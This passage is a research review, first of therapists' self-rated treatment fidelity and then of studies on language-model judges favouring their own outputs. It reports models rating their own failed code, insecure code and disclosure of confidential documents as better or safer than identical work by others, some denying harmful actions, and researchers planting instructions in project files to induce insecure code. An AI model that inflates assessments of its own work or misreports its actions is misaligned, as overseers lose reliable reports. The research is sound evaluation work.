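Therapists may also have looked more accurate in joint sessions because those sessions contained more techniques. Coders heard an average of 4.2 different techniques in a joint session and 2.4 in an individual one. A therapist who habitually reports a moderate amount of everything will look more accurate in joint sessions, whether or not she notices more. The therapists also chose which sessions to submit, and they may have chosen differently for the two formats.

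### A strict peer and generous parents

Family-based treatment for eating disorders puts parents in charge of getting their child to eat, and they attend the sessions. In *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, Couturier, Kimber and colleagues (2021) had four kinds of rater score the same sessions, led by eight therapists in Ontario. An expert and a peer, a social worker with basic training in the treatment, listened to recordings. The therapists and parents filled in the rating form straight after the session.

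The peer's ratings of individual items were the closest to the expert's. Of the 13 items from the first three sessions, the peer reached at least fair agreement with the expert (an intraclass correlation of .40 or more) on seven, the parents on four, and the therapists on two.

In the first session, the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7 were 5.00 from the expert, 5.62 from the therapists, 6.71 from the parents and 3.65 from the peer. The therapists' averages did not differ significantly from the expert's in any session tested, and Couturier and colleagues conclude that self-rating may be acceptable in ordinary clinics, where it is also much cheaper.

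That conclusion is hard to accept. Each comparison of averages used five to eight sets of ratings, so only a large gap would have been statistically significant. A therapist's average can also match the expert's when the individual scores are unrelated to the expert's, and a supervisor can't use such scores to tell which technique needs work. The peer was far too strict, but her scores were more useful for this, and a supervisor could correct for the strictness.

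The agreement figures come from the same few therapists, so they are imprecise too. The expert held monthly consultation calls with the therapists whose sessions she rated, so she was not a complete outsider. Still, the parents' scores are a reason to be wary of relying on witnesses, because the parents saw everything the therapist did and all gave full marks on one item.

### Teaching therapists to rate like observers

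If coders become reliable through training, therapists might too. In *Online Training of Community Therapists in Observational Coding of Family Therapy Techniques*, Hogue, Porter and colleagues (2021) gave 48 therapists a course of 32 short weekly exercises. In each exercise, the therapists watched a five-to-eight-minute video of an expert treating a family played by actors. They rated five techniques, only three of which appeared in the video, then saw the correct scores with an explanation.

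The therapists also overestimated the techniques in these videos, giving an average score of 1.78 when the correct score was 1.59. They spotted techniques that were present with success rates above 80%, but when a technique was absent, they correctly said so between 15% and 72% of the time, depending on the technique.

The therapists had no reason to flatter a stranger in a video, so some of the exaggeration in self-reports probably comes from a loose idea of what counts as a technique. The gap of .19 is not much smaller than the .25 by which the New York therapists overrated their own sessions, but the comparison is rough because the two groups of therapists rated different techniques.

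Hogue and colleagues compare an unreliable rater to a ruler that changes length with each use, and an inaccurate rater to a ruler that is the wrong length. The therapists' agreement with the correct scores was .00 in the first eight weeks, still poor after 24 weeks, and .64 in the last eight weeks. Only half of them were still doing the exercises by then, but those who finished had started out just as badly. Accuracy improved significantly only for techniques for getting family members to interact, which are perhaps the easiest to see.

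Learning to rate actors well is of little use if therapists still misjudge their own sessions. *Pilot Trial of Online Measurement Training and Feedback in Family Therapy* (2022) reports on the larger trial that included this course, with 84 therapists at nine sites. The therapists' reports on their own sessions became substantially more reliable and more accurate during the training. Coders who listened to the sessions found no change in how much family therapy the therapists did, but the therapists reported doing less, probably because they had stopped overcounting. A clinic with only the self-reports would have concluded that the training had led therapists to use the treatment less.

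All the therapists in the trial received the course, so some of the gain may come from practice with the form. Beckman and colleagues also saw self-ratings improve a little over a year, and a group that had six monthly sessions of feedback from coded tapes did no better than a group with ordinary supervision. But the supervisors in that study discussed only the coders' scores and never compared them with the practitioners' own ratings of the same sessions, whereas the online course corrected every rating a therapist made of a video. People may need feedback on their ratings, not just on their sessions, to learn to rate accurately, though no trial has compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

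### Conduct and the felt relationship

Outside observers have their clearest advantage over therapists in judging conduct that a recording captures. Two trained coders will count almost the same number of open questions, while the therapist's own impression may be unrelated to their count. Observers don't have this advantage in judging the therapeutic alliance, because they have to guess what the client feels.

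Many items fall between these two cases. Empathy is partly conduct, since a coder can hear whether a therapist responds to what the client has just said, but it also depends on whether the client felt understood. Preparation for a family session depends on the therapist's purpose as well as her words. *Testing the Community-Based Learning Collaborative (CBLC) implementation model*, a plan for a study of trauma treatment, cites research suggesting that observers and therapists supply different kinds of information, one fine-grained and the other broad, and that neither is superior. That is reasonable for questions about a treatment's purpose or direction, but much less convincing for questions about whether something happened in a particular session.

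In the phone-bill conversation, anyone can check the transcript to see whether the chatbot told the customer that the second charge was a refundable deposit. That is a question about conduct, while whether the customer felt brushed off is for the customer to say. The chatbot has the transcript in front of it when it answers, unlike a therapist working from memory. This may not be enough to make its answers accurate, since the therapists who watched videos still saw techniques that weren't there.

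## Whether models favour their own text when its author is hidden

A chatbot could overrate its own conversation because it favours the style it writes in, and would rate the same words as highly if someone else had written them. Researchers test for this by giving a language model two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and asking which is better without revealing who wrote which.

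A model that picks its own answer 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better 70% of the time. This percentage, called the self-win rate, isn't enough to tell which is true. Much of the research since 2024 has therefore looked for a better comparison.

### The basic test

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its summaries with those of the other two models and of human writers. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the judge's confidence in its own summary.

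The researchers had no independent measure of quality, but they could compare the judges with each other. If GPT-4 is 60% confident that its summaries are better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 agrees, GPT-3.5 should be 40% confident that its own are better. The two figures added up to more than 100% for each pair of models, so the judges could not both be right. But they may have had different preferences about summaries in general. A model that prefers short summaries will write short ones, and will also choose short ones by other writers.

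### Recognition and familiar wording

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the judges preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from other writers' with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after further training on 500 examples. Versions that recognised their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

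The researchers accepted that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident whenever they chose between two summaries, which could have strengthened both measures.

The other early explanation is that judges like familiar wording. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gives the first token probability p₁, the second p₂, and so on, each time using the tokens before it. The perplexity is then

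exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

The model's perplexity on a text is 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth.

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, explain that a model writes by producing likely tokens, and the same weights still make those tokens likely when it judges. They had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for judges' leniency and caption quality, all 12 favoured their own captions. The adjusted scores measure how unusual each judge's opinion of its own captions was, but not how many points the preference added.

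Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, report that Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and linked self-preference to perplexity. Model judges in that study rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators did. If familiar, low-perplexity wording is the cause, a judge doesn't have to recognise its own answer to favour it, and would favour another model's answer just as much if the wording were equally familiar.

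### Answers that can be checked

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven others on questions with a right answer: maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions, and programming tasks with automatic tests. The better a model did on the tasks, the more often it tended to choose its own answers, with correlations between .77 and .82. But the best-performing models were also the most accurate judges, so much of their self-preference was justified.

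The researchers then looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models, chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. On questions of fact, it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time.

A judge that makes few errors in its own answers can be right nearly every time it prefers its own answer and still miss most of those errors. For example, a judge's own answer might be the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, 96% of those choices are correct, but it has caught only one of its five errors.

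### Questions the judge can't answer

Even the 86% may not show favouritism. A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and might have accepted the same mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with stand-ins. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse. The competitor's answer stayed the same. Their measure of self-preference is

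probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing the stand-in

They reran four earlier experiments in this way, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method would have measured. In 44% of the experiments, no bias remained or the judge favoured the stand-in. The table shows some of the results.

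| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from stand-in (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Questions of fact | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Questions of fact | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Questions of fact | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

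The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both favoured the stand-ins over their own worse summaries, by 18 to 23 points. The experiment that started this line of research therefore looks like weak evidence of bias, although another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse.

The 89.6% is an average that combines judges that favour themselves with judges that do the opposite, so a single judge can still have a large bias. For Qwen2.5-72B, about 20 points remained on maths and on questions of fact. The original measure counts any choice of the worse answer as self-preference, so a judge that chose at random would score 50%. It is therefore unsurprising that a control for uncertainty removes most of the measured self-preference.

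The stand-ins are not perfect matches, because one wrong answer can contain an obvious slip and another a plausible argument. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only stand-ins with the same wrong answer as the judge. The samples for the best models are also small, because those models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's maths result, for example, comes from 20 questions.

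### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about the same quality instead of looking for errors. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They defined self-preference bias as

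bias = PIR − Null-PIR

PIR (probabilistic inclination ratio) is the share of equal pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer in both orders. Null-PIR, the baseline, comes from equal pairs written by two other models. The researchers designate one answer in each pair in advance and count how often the judge chooses it in both orders. They need this baseline because a judge easily swayed by order will seldom choose any answer in both orders, including its own.

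LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had a PIR of .741 and a Null-PIR of .434, for a bias of .307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a PIR of .193 and a Null-PIR of .422, for a bias of −.229, so it was much harder on its own answers than on others'. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three had a bias close to zero.

A model can show almost no self-preference and still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B scored .007 on both measures because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders of presentation. It also did no better than chance when one answer was clearly better. Thirteen of the models chose the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than .08, four disfavoured themselves by more than .08, and only three fell in between.

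Yang and colleagues say that subtracting Null-PIR also removes general preferences for a style, but this seems doubtful. Suppose a judge prefers numbered lists and usually writes them. It will often choose its own answers, which raises its PIR. In the pairs by other models, the designated answer is no more likely to contain a list than its competitor, so the preference barely affects the Null-PIR. The judge will appear to favour itself even if it favours other models' lists just as much.

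The result also depends on which answers the two scoring models rate as equal in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification in 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable given that the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. But some of the apparent bias, in either direction, may reflect real differences in quality that the scoring models missed.

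### Structured scoring

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by splitting up the judgement. The judge chose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won at least three of the five won overall. The idea is that an attractive style can sway a single overall verdict more easily than a direct judgement of which answer is more accurate.

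The method reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the judges still spotted clearly better answers about as well as before. The average covers only four models, all of which had strongly favoured their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three models' reductions averaged less than 20%. It is unclear whether the method would help a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores its own answers too low.

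Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is a simpler remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and even less often when the reasoning was long. Using the stand-in control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly. These results are compatible because reasoning can help a judge find the right answer without making it stricter with its own errors than with other models' errors.

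### Scoring against a checklist

A company may prefer to give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied 12 judges that scored answers this way. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a question. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by its average error rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both.

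Some of the checklists covered instructions that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. On these, 11 of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own text more often than other models' text, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The effect was larger for code, where judges had to say whether a program would pass particular tests. When its own programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly said they would pass 38% of the time, compared with 1.9% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.78.

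GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the other models, so its mistakes may be harder to see. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared it with three other strong models, using only tests that both programs had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own programs 5 to 12 times as often as theirs. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this. But GPT-5 may have misread a problem when it wrote the program and misread it again when judging, while a competitor could fail the same test because of an unrelated bug, which GPT-5 would notice.

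The researchers also used these data to test the two early explanations, this time with nine judges. They asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. This fits the recognition account, but the difference was small and uncertain for the verifiable instructions. A judge may also be more likely to claim a program because it already thinks the program is good.

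Perplexity was a weaker explanation. If familiar wording were the whole cause, the ratio should fall to 1 when the judge's own programs are compared with equally familiar ones. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48. On the instructions it was 0.94, close to 1, but there was little self-preference there to explain.

Checklists seem safer than direct comparisons. On the verifiable instructions, self-preference was significantly stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they used a checklist or gave a single score. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference here either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes were in its own favour, and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

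Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with checklists written by people. Many of its criteria are matters of opinion, so they used a majority vote of five models as the reference. Relative to its treatment of other models, GPT-5 inflated its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B inflated its own by 10.9. The two Llama judges wrongly passed their own answers less often than those of unrelated models (ratios of 0.80 and 0.71), but one of them, Llama 4 Scout, still inflated its own score by 2.6 points. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. These criteria are also the hardest to verify, which matters for companies that want ratings of tone and helpfulness.

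### Medical answers and consultations

Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The main measure is

average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

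A positive result means that the model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, since first place is rank 1. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured themselves. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions).

The table shows why the self-win rate is a poor measure. The average ranks are calculated from the reported win rates and differences.

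| Judge | Self-win rate | Average rank from itself | Average rank from others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always preferred its own answers, but the other judges also rated them highly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose its own answers less often, but its judgments of them differed much more from the other judges'. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though still slightly higher than the other judges did.

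However, the other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could not move itself up by much more than one place. Its score of 0.97 is almost the maximum, so we can't conclude that it is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's raw scores for its own answers can hide its preference for them. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5 but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marked the other models' answers down even more.

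The same models also played the physician in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The judges then read the transcripts and ranked the physicians. Each model again ranked its own consultations higher than the other models did, by 0.53 to 0.62 places on average, about half the effect for single answers. The effect may be smaller because the same simulated patient wrote half of every conversation, which left less text in the physician model's own style. The effect did not clearly change as the transcripts grew from two turns to eight.

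These results show that the judges' rankings differ in favour of their own answers, but they don't establish which rankings are right. The physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete, and the average of the seven other models is only a substitute for it. A model may sometimes detect a merit in its answer that the others miss. But all eight judges are unlikely to be right about their own answers, because moving one answer up a ranking always moves another down.

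### How much of the preference is bias

The amount of bias depends heavily on the task as well as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was harsh on its own answers to everyday requests, lenient with its own code, and showed no clear bias on the health checklists (a ratio of 0.93). The methods differ, so these results don't necessarily conflict, but no single correction for a model would work across all tasks. A company would have to test its model on the kind of conversation the company deals with.

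Much of the early evidence that models favour a text because they wrote it was not confirmed when studies used better controls. The remaining evidence is substantial for some strong models, but it still does not clearly separate favouritism from taste and repeated misunderstandings. For someone who needs accurate ratings, those are nearly as bad as favouritism. Suppose the phone company's chatbot wrongly tells the customer that the second charge is a refundable deposit, because it believes this. In a new session with the author hidden, the same model will probably still believe it and rate the explanation as correct. If the model would also accept this error from another chatbot, Roytburg and colleagues' method would find no self-preference, but the rating would still be wrong.

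Most blind tests also differ from the phone company's task because the judge chooses between competing answers, where self-preference tends to be strongest, instead of scoring one conversation. In this respect, the tests may exaggerate the problem.

In another respect, tests that hide the author may understate the bias, because the judge reads its own text as if someone else had written it. Even in the medical consultations, the model that had played the physician saw its own words in an anonymous transcript, alongside seven others. The phone company's chatbot, by contrast, sees its words as its own earlier turns, followed by the customer's thanks. Tests that hide the author can't measure what difference that makes.

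## How ratings change when a model treats the words as its own

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model is more lenient toward words that appear in the conversation as its own. They kept the work the same and changed only where the judge saw it, so the judge's stylistic preferences can't explain any change in the rating.

### The same work in three places

For the baseline rating, the model rates work shown in a user message in a new session. In the earlier-turn arrangement, which the phone company uses, the model rates work that appears in a previous assistant turn. In the same-turn arrangement, the model does the work and rates it in a single reply.

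The effect on each piece of work is

shift = self-rating − baseline rating

Suppose the chatbot rates its billing conversation 8 in the original session and 6 when it reads the same conversation as a quoted transcript. The shift is +2, which indicates leniency because higher scores are better. On a risk scale, leniency produces a negative shift. If the chatbot rates the risk of having disclosed a customer's address as 3 in the original session and 7 in the transcript, the shift is −4.

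Khullar and colleagues report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they list eleven. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. In the most informative task, the models fixed bugs in real software and rated the fixes for correctness on a ten-point scale. The software's tests then showed which fixes worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so there would be enough failures to detect.

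In another task, the researchers planted instructions in the project files to get models to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where this worked. The models then rated the code's security risk and said whether the project should accept it. In the computer-use tasks, they rated the risk of actions such as responding to a scam email or forwarding confidential documents. The simplest tasks used multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

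### Worse at finding failures

In the bug-fixing task, the baseline ratings separated working fixes from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in the same turn. When comparing a working fix with a failed one, the ratings put the two in the wrong order about 1% of the time at baseline, and 8% and 11% of the time in the other two conditions.

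Raising every rating by the same amount would have left the AUROC at 0.99. It fell because the ratings of failed fixes rose more than those of working ones. This may be partly because working fixes already scored high and had little room to rise, but the practical result is the same as with the selective chatbot in the earlier example.

In one of the unsafe-code settings, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the code was presented as the model's own. In the computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 at baseline, but 0 when it had just disclosed the document. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

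The computer-use averages may overstate the leniency because the researchers left out cases where a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. A model that denies an action may be treating it as unacceptable, so the remaining cases could lean towards leniency.

It isn't clear whether the bias is worse when the model rates its work in the same turn or in a later one. Khullar and colleagues conclude that it is strongest within a single turn, and the bug-fixing results support this. But approval of insecure code and leniency towards essays on ethical dilemmas rose especially when the work was in an earlier turn. A company therefore can't assume that asking for the score in a separate message makes it more accurate.

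Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer when it rated insecure code didn't reliably reduce the shift either. The shift did shrink in some cases, and the researchers suggest this is because a long stretch of reasoning makes the interaction less like a model rating what it has just written.

Models also tend to stand by their earlier choices, as *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports from tests of 19 models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, extends the idea to the confidence models state in their answers. A chatbot may likewise score its own conversation highly because it has already committed itself to its replies.

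### Why tests on other people's work look too good

Before a company relies on a chatbot's self-ratings, it might test them on old conversations that its staff have already scored. It would put an earlier chatbot's replies in the assistant turns, ask the new chatbot for ratings, and compare them with the staff's scores. This is an off-policy test because the new chatbot didn't write the replies.

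In the bug-fixing task, an off-policy test gave an AUROC of 0.99 in both the earlier-turn and same-turn arrangements. A company with that result would expect almost perfect ratings, but would get an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.89 when the model judged its own work. It would also set its thresholds wrongly. Suppose all the failures in the test scored below 6, so the company sends every conversation that scores below 6 to a supervisor. If the new chatbot gives its own failures a 7, the supervisor never sees them.

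An off-policy test can even make a model look too strict with itself. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate the harmfulness of essays they had not written, both with and without the essays presented as their own. Presenting the essays this way shifted ratings on a ten-point scale by between +0.74 (more lenient) for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −2.42 (harsher) for Gemma 3 27B. Seven of the ten models were harsher on essays presented as their own, and the average shift was −0.48.

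Off-policy tests sometimes detect the bias. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the same research, had models click a phishing link, an action they had not chosen. The models then rated the action as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. So leniency in an off-policy test is informative, but finding none is weak evidence that the model will judge its own conversations fairly.

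The researchers explain this by suggesting that models somehow recognise their own work. Another writer's words in an assistant turn may not read like something the model would have written, in which case placing them there has less effect. This is plausible, but the experiments don't show what the models recognise.

### A change of rater

A weakness of the comparison between 0.89 and 0.99 is that the paper gives conflicting accounts of which model did the rating. According to the graph's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in the on-policy test, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the off-policy test. According to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge throughout.

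If the caption is right, the two tests differed both in whether the judge had written the code and in which model was judging. Claude Sonnet 4 may be less sensitive to where the code appears, or better at finding GPT-5's mistakes. It might have reached 0.99 on its own code too. We therefore can't use the AUROCs to determine how much an off-policy test overstates a self-judge's accuracy.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 doesn't have this problem, because the 0.99 baseline also comes from on-policy ratings and only the arrangement changed.

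There is also better evidence that authorship matters. The researchers had models rate one another's code and calculated the average shift in ratings for each pair of judge and author. The shifts were concentrated in pairs where the judge and author were the same model. Each judge rated code by several authors, so differences in judges' general sensitivity to the arrangement can't explain this pattern. But average shifts don't show how well a judge separates good code from bad. An appendix describes telling the judge in these tests that a different model had written the work. If the researchers did that, some of the difference could come from what the judge was told about authorship.

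On the forum LessWrong, Gabriel Wu asked whether models were easier on their own work than on other models' work. Khullar and colleagues replied with further scores. The models showed little leniency towards their own code at baseline, but were clearly more lenient towards it in the earlier-turn arrangement. Wu accepted that the answer was yes.

Wu also noticed that almost all the other judges scored GPT-5's code lower than code from GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative. This doesn't undermine the shifts, which compare two ratings of the same code, but it is surprising given the baseline AUROC of 0.99. Perhaps the judges can rank one model's fixes well but can't compare fixes by different models.

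### Labels without a conversation

A company can also tell a judge who wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues tried this with insecure code in the baseline arrangement. They told the judge in some prompts that it had written the code, named another model as the author in others, and gave no author in the rest. Each judge's average ratings across these prompts typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10.

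*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined labels using work that contained none of the models' own wording. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as a character or an event, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models' tastes differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

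In the first experiment, the same ten models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, judges rated their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores, so they barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. Without these two judges, the advantage was 0.003 points.

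The effect averaged zero, but when the researchers analysed all ten judges and let it differ between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points. Some judges may well have favoured their own selections while others marked them down, as in the blind tests by Yang and colleagues. The zero average rules out a large bias common to all the models, at least for work without any style of its own.

In the second experiment, the researchers added labels saying who had made each selection. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without knowing who made them. The judge then scored each selection separately, once with a line that called it "your own selection" and once with a line that attributed it to "another language model", so one of the two labels was always false.

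The judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own" than when labeled as another model's. Scores differed by only 0.02 points depending on who had actually made the selection, and false labels had about the same effect as true ones. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label.

Most of that difference came from lower scores for work attributed to others. On average across the ten judges, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.15 points above the blind level, and the "another language model" label lowered them by 0.28. The pattern varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and left the rest almost unchanged, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. The sizes of the increase and the decrease are less certain than the total of 0.43, because they depend on blind scores from an earlier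 round.

The researchers repeated the labelling experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A label can therefore make a judge harsher as well as more generous, though it's unclear why a model would consider its own proposals less feasible.

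### Comparing the effects of labels

Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of labels, and Khullar and colleagues found almost none. We can compare the two results by dividing each difference by the range of the scale, which is 6 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Difference between labels | Scale | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story selections | 0.43 | 1 to 7 | 7% |
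| Chae and colleagues, research proposals (overall score) | 0.20 | 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure code | typically up to 0.5 | 0 to 10 | up to 5% |

The results don't contradict each other. The effect for research proposals, 2% of the range, would fall well within the differences that Khullar and colleagues regarded as small. Chae and colleagues could detect such effects because they scored the same selections repeatedly under both labels. The 7% effect for story ideas is somewhat larger, but the quality of a story idea is a matter of taste, and a judge may rely more on a label when it has less other evidence.

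The label had its largest effect on ratings of how far the story elements depended on one another, changing them by 0.57 points. Scores for this quality had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so Cohen's d was about 0.35. Although the effect is small on the rating scale, a company comparing two chatbots could easily mistake an effect of that size for a real difference in quality.

Chae and colleagues never put the work in an assistant turn, so their experiments don't show whether doing so has a stronger effect than a label. Khullar and colleagues compared the two and found that the assistant turn has the stronger effect. Omitting the author's name from a prompt therefore gives little protection if the work still appears as the judge's own earlier turns.

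Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B rarely changed its earlier answer when it could see that answer. This effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. With that label, Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. A company might therefore reduce the bias by telling its chatbot that someone else wrote the replies, but this would mean misleading its own judge, and the story experiment suggests that it could make the ratings too harsh.

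### Errors that models fix only for others

A judge that approves bad work may be unable to recognize the error, or may recognize it only when someone else appears to have made it. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) distinguished between these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there.

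Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model whose rate falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 openly available models that don't reason at length before they answer. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

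The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Tsui attributes the failure to training data, in which writers rarely make a mistake and then correct it. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Tsui found that the blind spot was small and sometimes negative in models trained to reason at length. That study measured whether a model corrects an error without being asked, which reasoning models have learned to do as they write. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't help, but they measured whether a model rates identical work differently when it appears as its own. A model could be good at correcting errors as it writes and still rate its finished work generously.

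The 64.5% figure can't be used to estimate how often a self-rating misses an error, because nobody asked the models to check anything, and a model that has just written an answer will often stop there. Asking directly may make a big difference. In a control experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer presented as its own. When asked for a final answer, Gemma abandoned the wrong one 74.5% of the time.

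Tsui's design also can't separate who seems to have made the error from where it occurs, because the model's own error appears partway through its reply and the user's error appears before the reply begins. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about the error's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it. Some causal evidence for this narrower claim comes from two small models, in which Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two positions. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user errors generally made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

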